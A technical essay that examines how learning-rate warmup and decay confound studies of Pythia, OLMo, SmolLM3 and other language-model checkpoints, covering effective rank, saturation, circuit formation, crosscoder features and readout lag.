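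Across Pythia checkpoints, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank ranged from −0.64 to −0.89, depending on model size. Accuracy, effective rank and the learning rate all change over a run, so any two of them can easily be strongly correlated. Effective rank is also a poor measure of how long a model has trained. For the 1B OLMo 2 model, the paper reports that effective rank correlates negatively with SciQ accuracy, which tends to rise with training, but it describes effective rank as increasing with longer pretraining in its fine-tuning experiment. Both can be true over different stretches of the run, but then the same effective rank may occur at several points in training.

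Compression also doesn't show that representations become clearer. Keeping only the 10 strongest directions of Pythia-1B's activations reduced SciQ accuracy from 83.8% to 22.5%, about chance level. Removing only those 10 directions gave 84.9%. Most of what the model needed for this test was in the weaker directions, which compression shrinks relative to the stronger ones.

### Changing only the final learning rate

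Kulkarni and colleagues test the schedule more directly. Their suite of 108 models covers six sizes, from 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, and varies one training setting at a time. Their table lists the baseline setting five times, so each size has 14 distinct settings rather than 18. To test annealing, they trained models on 8 billion tokens with cosine schedules that ended at 0, 1% or 10% of the peak rate.

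The directions below come from the paper's main text and appendix. Cosine similarity measures how closely vectors point the same way. Isotropy measures how evenly the readout's vectors spread over its main directions.

| Measure | As the final rate rises from 0 to 10% of the peak |
|---|---|
| Loss | Rises |
| Effective rank of the readout | Little change up to 1%, higher at 10% |
| Cosine similarity within the readout | Falls |
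| Effective rank of last-layer activations | Falls |
| Cosine similarity of activations | Inconsistent |
| Isotropy of the readout | Inconsistent |

The paper describes the fall in the readout's cosine similarity as substantial and the changes in its effective rank as minimal, but shows their sizes only in plots. All three schedules cut the learning rate by at least 90% from its peak, so the paper compares more complete annealing with less complete annealing. A checkpoint saved at the peak rate might differ more.

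In the table, fuller annealing lowers the effective rank of the readout but raises that of the activations. A researcher could therefore defend the claim that annealing compresses the model or the claim that it expands it, depending on which matrix they measure.

The activation result also bears on the phases that Li and colleagues measured in the last-layer activations of Pythia and OLMo 2. Effective rank fell there while the learning rate was falling. If the small OLMo-style models are a guide, a lower final rate should have raised effective rank, so the schedule may have made the compression look smaller than it was. I would put limited weight on this, because those small models have at most 75 million parameters and the activation results are generally less consistent than those for the readout.

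Kulkarni and colleagues read the fall in cosine similarity as a sign that the vectors are converging and the model is overfitting. That seems backwards, since lower cosine similarity means the vectors point in less similar directions. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they interpret a similar fall in models with larger token budgets as vectors spreading out.

Weight decay may explain the change in the readout, since its effect weakens as the learning rate falls. In a separate comparison, Kulkarni and colleagues found that weaker weight decay lowered the readout's effective rank, as annealing does. This is probably because weaker decay restrains the strongest directions less.

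### What counts as matched training

The effect of data is harder to isolate in this suite. Models with larger token budgets had a higher readout rank, which suggests that more data and fuller annealing have opposite effects on rank. On a cosine run, these effects could cancel, and a researcher who saw no change between early and final checkpoints might wrongly conclude that neither data nor annealing affected rank.

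But the batch size grew with the token budget, from 32 sequences at 8 billion tokens to 512 at 128 billion, and larger batches raised the readout's effective rank even when the amount of data stayed the same. The suite also includes models trained on 8 billion and 128 billion tokens that both used batches of 512, and comparing those would be better.

Effective rank was also a weak guide to performance. Across the suite, a higher readout rank went with a lower loss, with a correlation of −0.70. After controlling for the training settings, the correlation shrank to −0.13 in one of the paper's tables and −0.26 in another. Using one matrix for both the input embeddings and the readout raised the readout's effective rank without consistently lowering the loss. At 4 million parameters, the rank rose from 49% to 56%, but the loss rose from 6.68 to 6.78. At 75 million, the rank rose from 85% to 88%,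 and the loss fell from 4.62 to 4.59.

A low rank did matter for some purposes. The 4M models with the weakest weight decay had very low readout ranks and a good loss, but quantization damaged them badly. But after fine-tuning, models with weak weight decay tended to have the lowest loss on the original kind of text.

Kulkarni and colleagues therefore recommend using geometric measures to diagnose training, not to choose models. They also recommend comparing these measures only between models with matched training settings, and alongside tests of performance. Checkpoints from a single cosine run differ in learning rate, and therefore in the actual strength of weight decay, even though they look matched. Following the advice would mean comparing checkpoints from a constant-rate phase with each other, or annealing each checkpoint in the same way before comparing them.

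### Why some small Pythia models get worse

The smallest Pythia models, those with up to 160 million parameters, perform worse late in training than they did earlier, which researchers call saturation. This is odd under a cosine schedule, because a falling learning rate normally lowers the loss.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, attribute saturation to the softmax bottleneck. A model scores each next token by comparing its hidden state with that token's row in the readout. If the hidden state has d dimensions, a table of scores for many contexts has a rank of at most d, however large the vocabulary is. A model with 64 dimensions and 50,304 tokens can't represent every pattern of probabilities found in real text. Godey and colleagues found that models with fewer than about 1,000 hidden dimensions tended to develop degenerate representations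 late in pretraining, and that their performance suffered.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested this by training an OLMo-style model with Pythia-14M's configuration. The only architectural difference was that its attention and feed-forward layers ran in sequence instead of in parallel, as Pythia's do.

| Model | Readout's effective rank | Loss late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | Drops sharply | Gets worse |
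| OLMo-14M, matched training | No collapse | Does not get worse |
| OLMo-14M, 8 billion tokens, batches of 32 | Falls gradually to a much lower level | Does not get worse |

The third model shows that a low effective rank is not enough to cause saturation. The comparison doesn't support the paper's other claim, that a low rank is not necessary for saturation, because the only model that saturated also lost rank. The second model is evidence against the softmax bottleneck as a full explanation, since it did not saturate despite having the same narrow hidden state as Pythia-14M and training for as long.

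The decline is hard to blame on the schedule alone, because both models went through the same learning-rate decay and only Pythia-14M got worse. Learning-rate decay could still contribute if it does harm only in combination with something specific to Pythia. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect the parallel attention, and they also found that the largest singular value was much higher in Pythia-14M than in their own models. Overly large weights might become a problem just as weight decay weakens, though nobody has tested this. Continuing Pythia-14M from before the drop at a constant learning rate would show whether it still saturates.

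Late changes that developmental studies find in the smallest Pythia models may therefore not generalise. They could come from more data, the lower learning rate, or a fault that a closely matched model doesn't have.

### Equal scores, different models

*MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes another case in which the peak learning rate mattered more than the benchmark suggested. The researchers pretrained models at four peak rates on about 1 trillion tokens each, with a linear decay to 10% of the peak. They then gave each model the same mid-training, a shorter stage on more specialised text, and tested it on MMLU.

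| Peak rate | Rate at the end of pretraining | Effective rank | MMLU after pretraining | MMLU after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0004 | 21.98 | 27.92 | 36.31 |
| 0.002 | 0.0002 | 20.19 | 27.67 | 33.95 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 14.22 | 26.87 | 29.02 |
| 0.0004 | 0.00004 | 7.81 | 27.50 | 27.55 |

The four scores were within about one point of each other after pretraining but spanned almost nine points after mid-training, in the same order as the effective ranks. Zhao and colleagues, who call the study preliminary, conclude that higher learning rates produce richer representations and that effective rank might be an early sign of them.

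The similar scores after pretraining are weak evidence that the models were equally good, because all four scores were close to chance and the test could barely have distinguished the models. The model with the lowest peak learning rate may have been undertrained, since its learning rate was a tenth of that in the top row throughout and it would have moved less far along the river valley.

Mid-training also didn't change the learning rate equally for all four models. Its rate of 0.00036 was slightly below the rate at which the first model ended pretraining, but nine times the rate at which the last one did. With only four models, and with peak rate, effective rank and final score all in the same order, the experiment can't show that effective rank helps predict the final score once the peak rate is known.

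All four models had trained on the same number of tokens and completed the same share of the schedule, yet their effective ranks differed by a factor of 2.8. Those two quantities don't determine a model's geometry, so a short run and a long run with different peak rates are poorly matched for comparing geometry, even if both have finished annealing.

### SmolLM3 at the start of its decay

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compares ways of measuring how far a model shares representations between languages. The 29 SmolLM3 checkpoints it tests come from three stages of training and happen to cover the point at which the learning rate began to fall.

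One measure reduces each layer's activations to the directions that account for 98% of their variance, then counts how many tokens look more typical of another language than of their own. At the first checkpoint (step 40,000), the measure was already high across a band of 22 layers. The band widened to 30 layers in the third stage, which starts at about step 4.22 million.

Holmström and colleagues attribute the widening to reasoning training in that stage, but the learning rate probably began to fall at the same time. SmolLM3 was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens over about 4.72 million steps, which puts step 4.22 million at roughly 10 trillion tokens. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw the decay begin and the quantization error jump at that point. Either the decay or the change in training text could therefore have caused the widening. The same is true of the jumps in quantization error and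 forgetting in SmolLM3, which also coincide with the change in text.

The meaning of the wider band is also unclear. In the finished model, the layers with high values had almost all their variance in two directions, and a probe on those two directions identified the language no better than chance. A probe on the remaining directions was 96–99% accurate. The measure was high because information about language lay outside the part of the activations used to calculate it. Holmström and colleagues themselves recommend a different measure, based on each token's nearest neighbours in the full set of activations.

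The widening in the third stage may therefore reflect more layers concentrating their variance in a few directions, rather than more sharing between languages. Probes on the full activations identified the language with at least 96% accuracy at every layer of every finished model, whether or not the layer's variance was concentrated in this way. Variance can shift a great deal between directions without changing how easily a probe can read such information.

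## Dating when circuits and abilities appear in Pythia

Researchers often use intermediate checkpoints to date when a model learns something. How much the schedule confounds such a date depends on where in the run it falls. Many of the best-known transitions in Pythia happen within the first 30 billion tokens, before the learning rate has fallen noticeably, so cosine decay can't have caused them. But several happen near the end of warmup, at 3.0 billion tokens, when the rate is still rising or has just stopped, and the rise may have affected their timing.

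### Circuits in the first few billion tokens

A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to perform a particular task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of their four tasks was indirect object identification, in which the model should prefer "Mary" to "John" after a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

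For each connection inside the model, the researchers estimated how much performance would drop if the connection carried activations from a sentence with the names swapped. They then took the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance and included no more than 5% of all connections.

These circuits consist mainly of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Induction heads continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text, and name-mover heads copy the right name to the output. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in task performance. In Pythia, 2 billion tokens is step 954, when the learning rate had risen to 67% of its peak. By 8 billion tokens, it had peaked and fallen slightly,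 to 99.9% of the peak.

These dates were similar at every model size. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the data may explain this, because all the models were trained on the same text and would learn the most common patterns first. But all the models also share a learning-rate warmup that ends at 3.0 billion tokens, and the low rate during warmup would slow learning in each of them until about the same point. Olsson and colleagues had earlier found that induction heads formed between 2 and 5 billion tokens in other models. This makes an explanation specific to Pythia's warmup less likely, though those models may have had similar warmups.

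The 6.9B and 12B models learned indirect object identification more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which surprised the researchers. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia 6.9b*, the two largest models trained at a peak learning rate of 0.00012, compared with 0.0003 for the 410M model and 0.001 for the 70M. The lower peak is an obvious possible explanation, but larger models usually need smaller steps, so a lower rate does not necessarily make them learn more slowly.

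### What happens to a circuit afterwards

In the same study's 160M model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The learning rate fell by only 2% in between, so the schedule can't explain the change. The model's main successor head, which predicts the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost its role to another head near the end of training. By then the learning rate was close to its minimum, and either the decay or the extra data could have caused the swap.

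Individual heads joined and left the circuit, but the method of solving the task did not change. Tigges and colleagues tested this by disabling groups of heads and measuring the share of the relevant effect that each step of the method accounted for. The shares stayed high from the circuit's formation to the end of the run, above 70% for the heads that directly select the name.

The confound barely weakens this conclusion because nothing changed between the early and final checkpoints. A lower learning rate could have cancelled out the effect of more data only if the two effects were opposite and equal throughout the run, in several models. The absolute strengths could still have changed while the shares stayed the same, since a step can account for 70% of a weak effect or a strong one.

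Their findings about which components make up a circuit are more vulnerable to confounding by the learning-rate schedule. Circuits grew more similar to the final circuit over time, but each weight moves roughly in proportion to the learning rate. Two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart should therefore differ less near the end of the run, when the rate is lower, even if training has not otherwise settled. Larger models also had more stable circuits, but they trained at lower peak rates, 0.00016 for the 2.8B model against 0.001 for the 70M.

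### One set of features for several checkpoints

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from several checkpoints at once. It represents each piece of text with one set of features shared across checkpoints, but uses separate directions for each checkpoint to reconstruct its activations from those features. This lets researchers track the same feature as it appears, persists or fades during training.

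Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used this method to study how models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. They looked for jumps in accuracy and in the similarity of middle-layer activations, then trained crosscoders on the checkpoints around those jumps. For Pythia-1B, they chose the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, which correspond to steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000 at 2 million tokens per step.

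Accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90% between the first and third of these checkpoints, then stayed level. To find the features behind it, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would drop if they set a feature to zero. They expressed the result as a share:

share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effects| at all the checkpoints compared

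In a comparison of the last three checkpoints, a feature that detects prepositions mattered almost exclusively in the final model, with shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99.

| Finding | Tokens seen | Learning rate, share of peak | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues: induction heads appear | Soon after 2 billion | 67% and rising | Early with early |
| Name-mover heads appear | 2 to 8 billion | 67%, then 100% | Early with early |
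| One name-mover head stops | 4 to 30 billion | 100%, then 98% | Early with early |
| Method of solving the task stays the same | Formation to 300 billion | About 100%, then 10% | Early with final |
| Bayazit and colleagues: verb agreement appears | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion | 4%, 36%, 100% | Early with early |
| Some features matter only at the end | 1, 4 and 286 billion | 36%, 100%, 10% | Early with final |

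Bayazit and colleagues kept to one run per model so that they could attribute changes to pretraining, not to a different tokenizer, data mix or objective. This rules out those explanations, but the learning rate is part of pretraining and changes along with the data. The claim that a feature belongs specifically to the final model therefore depends on the learning-rate decay, although their conclusion that verb agreement emerges early doesn't.

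The shares can also shift when no feature changes relative to the others. Suppose a feature has the same effect at all three checkpoints, so each share is one third. If annealing made the final model more confident and doubled every feature's effect at that checkpoint, the shares would become 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, and the feature would look more specific to the end of training.

In two of the published examples, a feature's importance falls and then rises again. The shares of importance at the first, middle and last checkpoints were 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 for a "man" feature, and 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 for a "woman" feature. The learning rate at those checkpoints was 36%, 100% and 10% of its peak. Two features selected for illustration are far too few to attribute this pattern to the schedule, and training on more data can also make importance fall and rise. A cooldown branch from step 2,000 would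 show whether such features regain importance when only the learning rate falls.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also followed features with crosscoders. They found that most features begin to form around one point in training and that more complex ones emerge later. They also distinguish a phase of learning statistics from a phase of learning features. In a Pythia run, learning-rate decay would not confound an order like this if the complex features formed within the first 30 billion tokens. For features that first appear much later, the falling learning rate is a possible cause.

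The choice of checkpoints therefore matters. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024), a study of how models repeat text from their context, used 18 Pythia checkpoints. Eight are from warmup, five are from between steps 2,000 and 10,000, and five are from between step 30,000 and the end. The learning rate is at least 99% of its peak throughout the middle group, so those five checkpoints can be compared with one another almost as if they came from a constant-rate run.

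### A change dated to the middle of the decay

The original *Pythia* paper reports that much later, after step 65,000, accuracy in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to depend on how often the relevant terms appeared in the training text. At that step, the learning rate was 62% of its peak and falling at nearly its fastest rate.

One test was multiplication. The table gives the percentage-point difference in accuracy between problems with the most common numbers and those with the rarest, when the prompt included a few worked examples.

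| Step | Learning rate, share of peak | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 99% | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 85% | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 62% | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 37% | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 17% | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 10% | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The falling learning rate is not enough to produce this pattern, because the 1B model went through the same relative decay and its gap hardly grew. The decay also doesn't easily explain the start of the rise. In the 2.8B model, the gap nearly tripled between steps 13,000 and 39,000, while the amount of data seen tripled and the learning rate fell by only about an eighth.

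After that, the effects of the data and the learning rate are hard to separate. The 2.8B model's largest later increase, 20 points, came while the rate fell from 37% to 17% of its peak. Qi and colleagues found that unfinished schedules hurt performance on mathematics far more than on multiple-choice questions, so annealing could plausibly affect arithmetic. If annealing helps with familiar numbers first, it would widen the gap. Annealing the 2.8B model from step 39,000 would show how much of the final 66 points was already attainable at that step.

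### The schedule correction

In the first Pythia release, late comparisons between model sizes had an additional problem, because only the 6.9B and 12B models decayed to a rate of zero. The difference from the smaller models' 10% floor was negligible early on and grew throughout the decay:

| Share of the run completed | Rate with a 10% floor | Rate with a zero floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 98% |
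| 50% | 56% | 51% |
| 90% | 12% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% |

Accounting for the learning-rate schedule would hardly change a date that falls within the first 30 billion tokens. But if a property appeared only in the last tenth of training and only in the two largest models, either their size or their lower final learning rate could have caused it.

On 31 March 2023, EleutherAI replaced the first release with a retrained suite that used the 10% learning-rate floor at every size, and the researchers reran all the analyses in the *Pythia* paper on it. The retraining also added the checkpoints before step 1,000, which are needed to date most changes during warmup.

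Model names don't always show which release a study used. EleutherAI renamed the sizes in January 2023, before it replaced the weights, so "Pythia-13B" indicates the first release but "Pythia-12B" could be either. The correction gave every model the same shape of schedule, but peak learning rates in the current release still differ more than eightfold between the 70M and 12B models.

### When the output lags behind the hidden state

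Even without any decay, the date when a model starts giving correct answers may differ from the date when it learns the information behind them. Matteo He and colleagues at the University of Cambridge examined this gap in *Learning to Read Out*. If h is the hidden state and w is a token's row in the readout, the token's score changes between two checkpoints by

Δscore = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

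The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout, and the third from both changing together. We can't tell from a rise in the score alone which term caused it.

Suppose the hidden state is (1, 1) after a plural subject and (1, −1) after a singular one, and the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (0.5, 0.1). "Are" then beats "is" by 0.6 after plurals and by 0.4 after singulars, so the model always answers "are" and is right half the time. A probe could use the second number of the hidden state to be right every time. If the difference between the rows becomes (0.5, 0.8), the margins become 1.3 and −0.3, and the model answers correctly every time, although the hidden states have not changed.

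He et al. found this kind of gap in Pythia-6.9B. By step 512, a probe on the hidden states could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Readouts from other intermediate checkpoints did no better on those states. Probes on the prompt's tokens alone also stayed near chance, so the hidden states contained information that the individual words did not.

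The probe's results and the model's own output come from the same checkpoint, so both reflect the same training data and learning rate. The schedule therefore can't confound the comparison between them, though it may affect how large the gap is and how long it lasts.

To follow the readout itself, the researchers fitted a crosscoder to its weights, rather than to activations, at 32 checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the readout reorganized most between step 512 and about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. This window stood out from chance alignments of the measurements at all three sizes, and 20 of the 21 dictionaries they fitted gave the same window. In OLMo-2-7B, the change peaked 1% to 3% of the way through the main training stage, but that could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

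In the 160M model, probes also became able to sort the readout's rows into dictionary categories, such as nouns for animals. Their median accuracy rose from 50% at initialization to 87% at the end of training, and they could read all 35 categories by step 1,000.

The window contains the end of warmup, and the learning rate rises from 36% to 100% of its peak within it. The readout's raw movement was largest just before the window, in the checkpoint intervals ending at step 256 or 512, when the rate was no more than 36% of its peak. This is some evidence that the learning rate doesn't simply determine when the readout changes.

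These results complicate some of the circuit dates. The window covers about 1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens, which includes when induction heads appear and overlaps with when name movers appear. Tigges and colleagues measured some of their heads through the readout, so a head might have been working before the readout made it detectable.

Using the final readout on early hidden states doesn't solve the problem, because a later readout is not a neutral measure. For Pythia-1B at step 1,000, the final readout raised accuracy on verb agreement from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy dropped to 56.6% when the researchers rotated that readout to match the early one as closely as possible. The evidence from ordinary text is more solid. The readout from step 1,000 lowered the prediction loss on hidden states from step 256 by 1.50 nats, and a later readout still did better than the earlier one after the researchers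 aligned the two.

### Changing how fast the readout learns

The Cambridge team then tested whether the learning rate affects these dates. They trained 31-million-parameter models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in the same order and from the same starting weights. Three models differed only in the readout's learning rate. A fourth kept the normal rate but had a warmup of 715 steps instead of 1,430.

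| Run | Step at which the median feature peaks | Step of greatest change in feature strength | Loss at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout rate × 0.25 | 128 | 2,048 | 3.405 |
| Normal | 64 | 1,024 | 3.381 |
| Readout rate × 4 | 32 | 512 | 3.369 |
| Normal, warmup halved | 64 | 1,024 | 3.350 |

A faster readout developed earlier, and the model's outputs caught up with its hidden states sooner. At step 128, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 1.20 nats below the normal run's and 2.08 nats below the slowest-readout run's. By the last step, step 4,769, all four losses were within 0.06 nats of one another.

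Those last losses were measured before annealing, because the runs followed Pythia's 143,000-step cosine schedule and stopped when the learning rate was still within 0.2% of its peak. Annealing might widen or narrow the remaining differences. Each setting was also run only once. The readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these models but only about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the readout's learning rate may matter less in larger models.

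Halving the warmup left both dates unchanged, which seems to suggest that warmup doesn't affect them. A simple calculation shows why this test could easily have missed an effect. During a warmup of W steps, the readout's rates up to step t add up to

m · t² / (2W)

in units of the peak rate, where m is the readout's multiplier. Suppose that a feature peaks when this total reaches a fixed amount S. Then

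t = √(2WS/m)

Quadrupling the readout's learning rate should halve t, and two successive fourfold increases did reduce it from 128 to 64 to 32. The other date follows the same pattern, although at the slowest setting it falls after warmup, where the formula no longer strictly applies.

Halving W should divide t by only about 1.4. The median peak would move from step 64 to about step 45, and the greatest change from step 1,024 to about step 724. The team saved checkpoints mostly at powers of two, so each predicted step falls midway between two checkpoints on a log scale. A shift of this size could occur without changing the recorded step.

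Other measurements suggest that halving the warmup had some effect. The share of features that stayed strong throughout fell from 40% to 1%, and the share that faded early rose from 22% to 44%. Both moved towards the values in the run with the fastest readout. He and colleagues rely little on these categories because they are sensitive to the chosen thresholds. The early gap between the probe and the model's output also shrank.

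The team trained a fifth model with a warmup of 5,720 steps but left it out because training ended before its learning rate reached the peak. That run would be a better test for these dates. Quadrupling the warmup should double t, moving the median peak from step 64 to 128 and the greatest change from step 1,024 to 2,048. Both dates fall well before the run ended, and other researchers could detect both shifts using the checkpoints the team has released.

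### A warmup that did move a date

In *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion*, Müller, Gonon and colleagues (2026) ran a control experiment with finer time resolution on a different kind of model, a diffusion language model with 170 million parameters. They argued that such models learn which tokens can fill a gap before they learn how common each one is. For instance, a model would first learn that "end" and "rest" both fit the gap in "the … of", and only later learn which is more frequent.

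The model's rankings were compared with the tokens that filled the same gaps in held-out web text. Each date in the table is the first checkpoint at which a score had reached 90% of its total gain during the run.

| What the model learns | Original schedule, average of three runs | With a 384-step warmup, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens fit | 116 million tokens | 187 million |
| The most common one | 234 million | 192 million |
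| Which of two is more common | 247 million | 256 million |

Adding the warmup delayed the first ability by about 70 million tokens. The order stayed the same, but the gap between the first two abilities shrank from about 118 million tokens to 5 million. All the reported dates are multiples of about 4.9 million tokens, so the two abilities were probably only one checkpoint apart. That is too close to tell from a single run which came first. The third ability still came clearly later, so the broader claim that models learn what fits before exact frequencies has some support under both schedules.

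Summing the learning rate over training steps predicts the first date well. At 409,600 tokens per step, 116 million tokens is step 284. A linear warmup of 384 steps has the same summed learning rate as 192 steps at the full rate, so it should delay the date by 192 steps, to step 476. That is 195 million tokens, close to the observed 187 million.

The same calculation predicts that the second ability appears at 313 million tokens, far later than the observed 192 million. The way the ability is dated may explain part of this gap. The date is when the score reaches 90% of its total gain, which depends on its highest value within a window of 354 million tokens. In a longer run by Müller and colleagues, the score for the most common token didn't peak until 452 million tokens. If the warmup kept the score from rising as far within the window, the model would reach 90% of that smaller gain sooner,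 and the ability would seem to appear earlier.

This result doesn't contradict the one from the 31M models. Müller and colleagues added a warmup where there had apparently been none and could detect shifts of about 12 steps, whereas the Cambridge team only halved an existing warmup and had widely spaced checkpoints. Dates in Pythia could be similarly sensitive to warmup. If an ability that appears at step 1,000 depended only on the sum of the learning rates up to that point, it would appear at about step 350 without warmup, after 0.7 billion tokens instead of 2.1 billion. But the same rule failed for the second diffusion date, so correcting published dates this way is risky. It would be safer to train small models with several warmup lengths and save checkpoints every few steps around the transition.
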